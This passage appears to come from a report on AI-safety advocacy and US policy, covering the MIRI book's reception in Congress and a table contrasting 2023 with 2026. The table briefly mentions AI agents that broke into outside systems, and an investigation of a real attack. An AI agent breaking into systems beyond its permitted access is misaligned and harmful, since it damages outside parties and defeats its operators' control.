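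MIRI, one of the field's old organisations, also reached Congress through a new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi credits the book with persuading Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, before the summer's incidents. Soares recalled that about six members came through a meeting planned with one representative, and they asked how much time was left and what they should do. Even after three years of hearings and briefings, Congress had evidently not absorbed the field's proposals.

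| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What raised the alarm | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | AI agents that broke into outside systems |
| Main signatories of open letters | Scientists, executives and other public figures | Employees of AI companies |
| Evidence of danger | Mostly arguments, surveys and early tests | An investigation of a real attack |
| Federal response | Compulsory reports, under an executive order | Voluntary testing and a voluntary agreement with companies |
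| Campaign spending on AI | Little organised spending | More than $110 million by two networks |

The field was better prepared in 2026 than in 2023 and had stronger evidence, but by early November it had obtained weaker federal rules, partly because Trump prefers voluntary agreements. The Democrats who won control of Congress in November may want binding rules, and Wiener will be one of the new House members.
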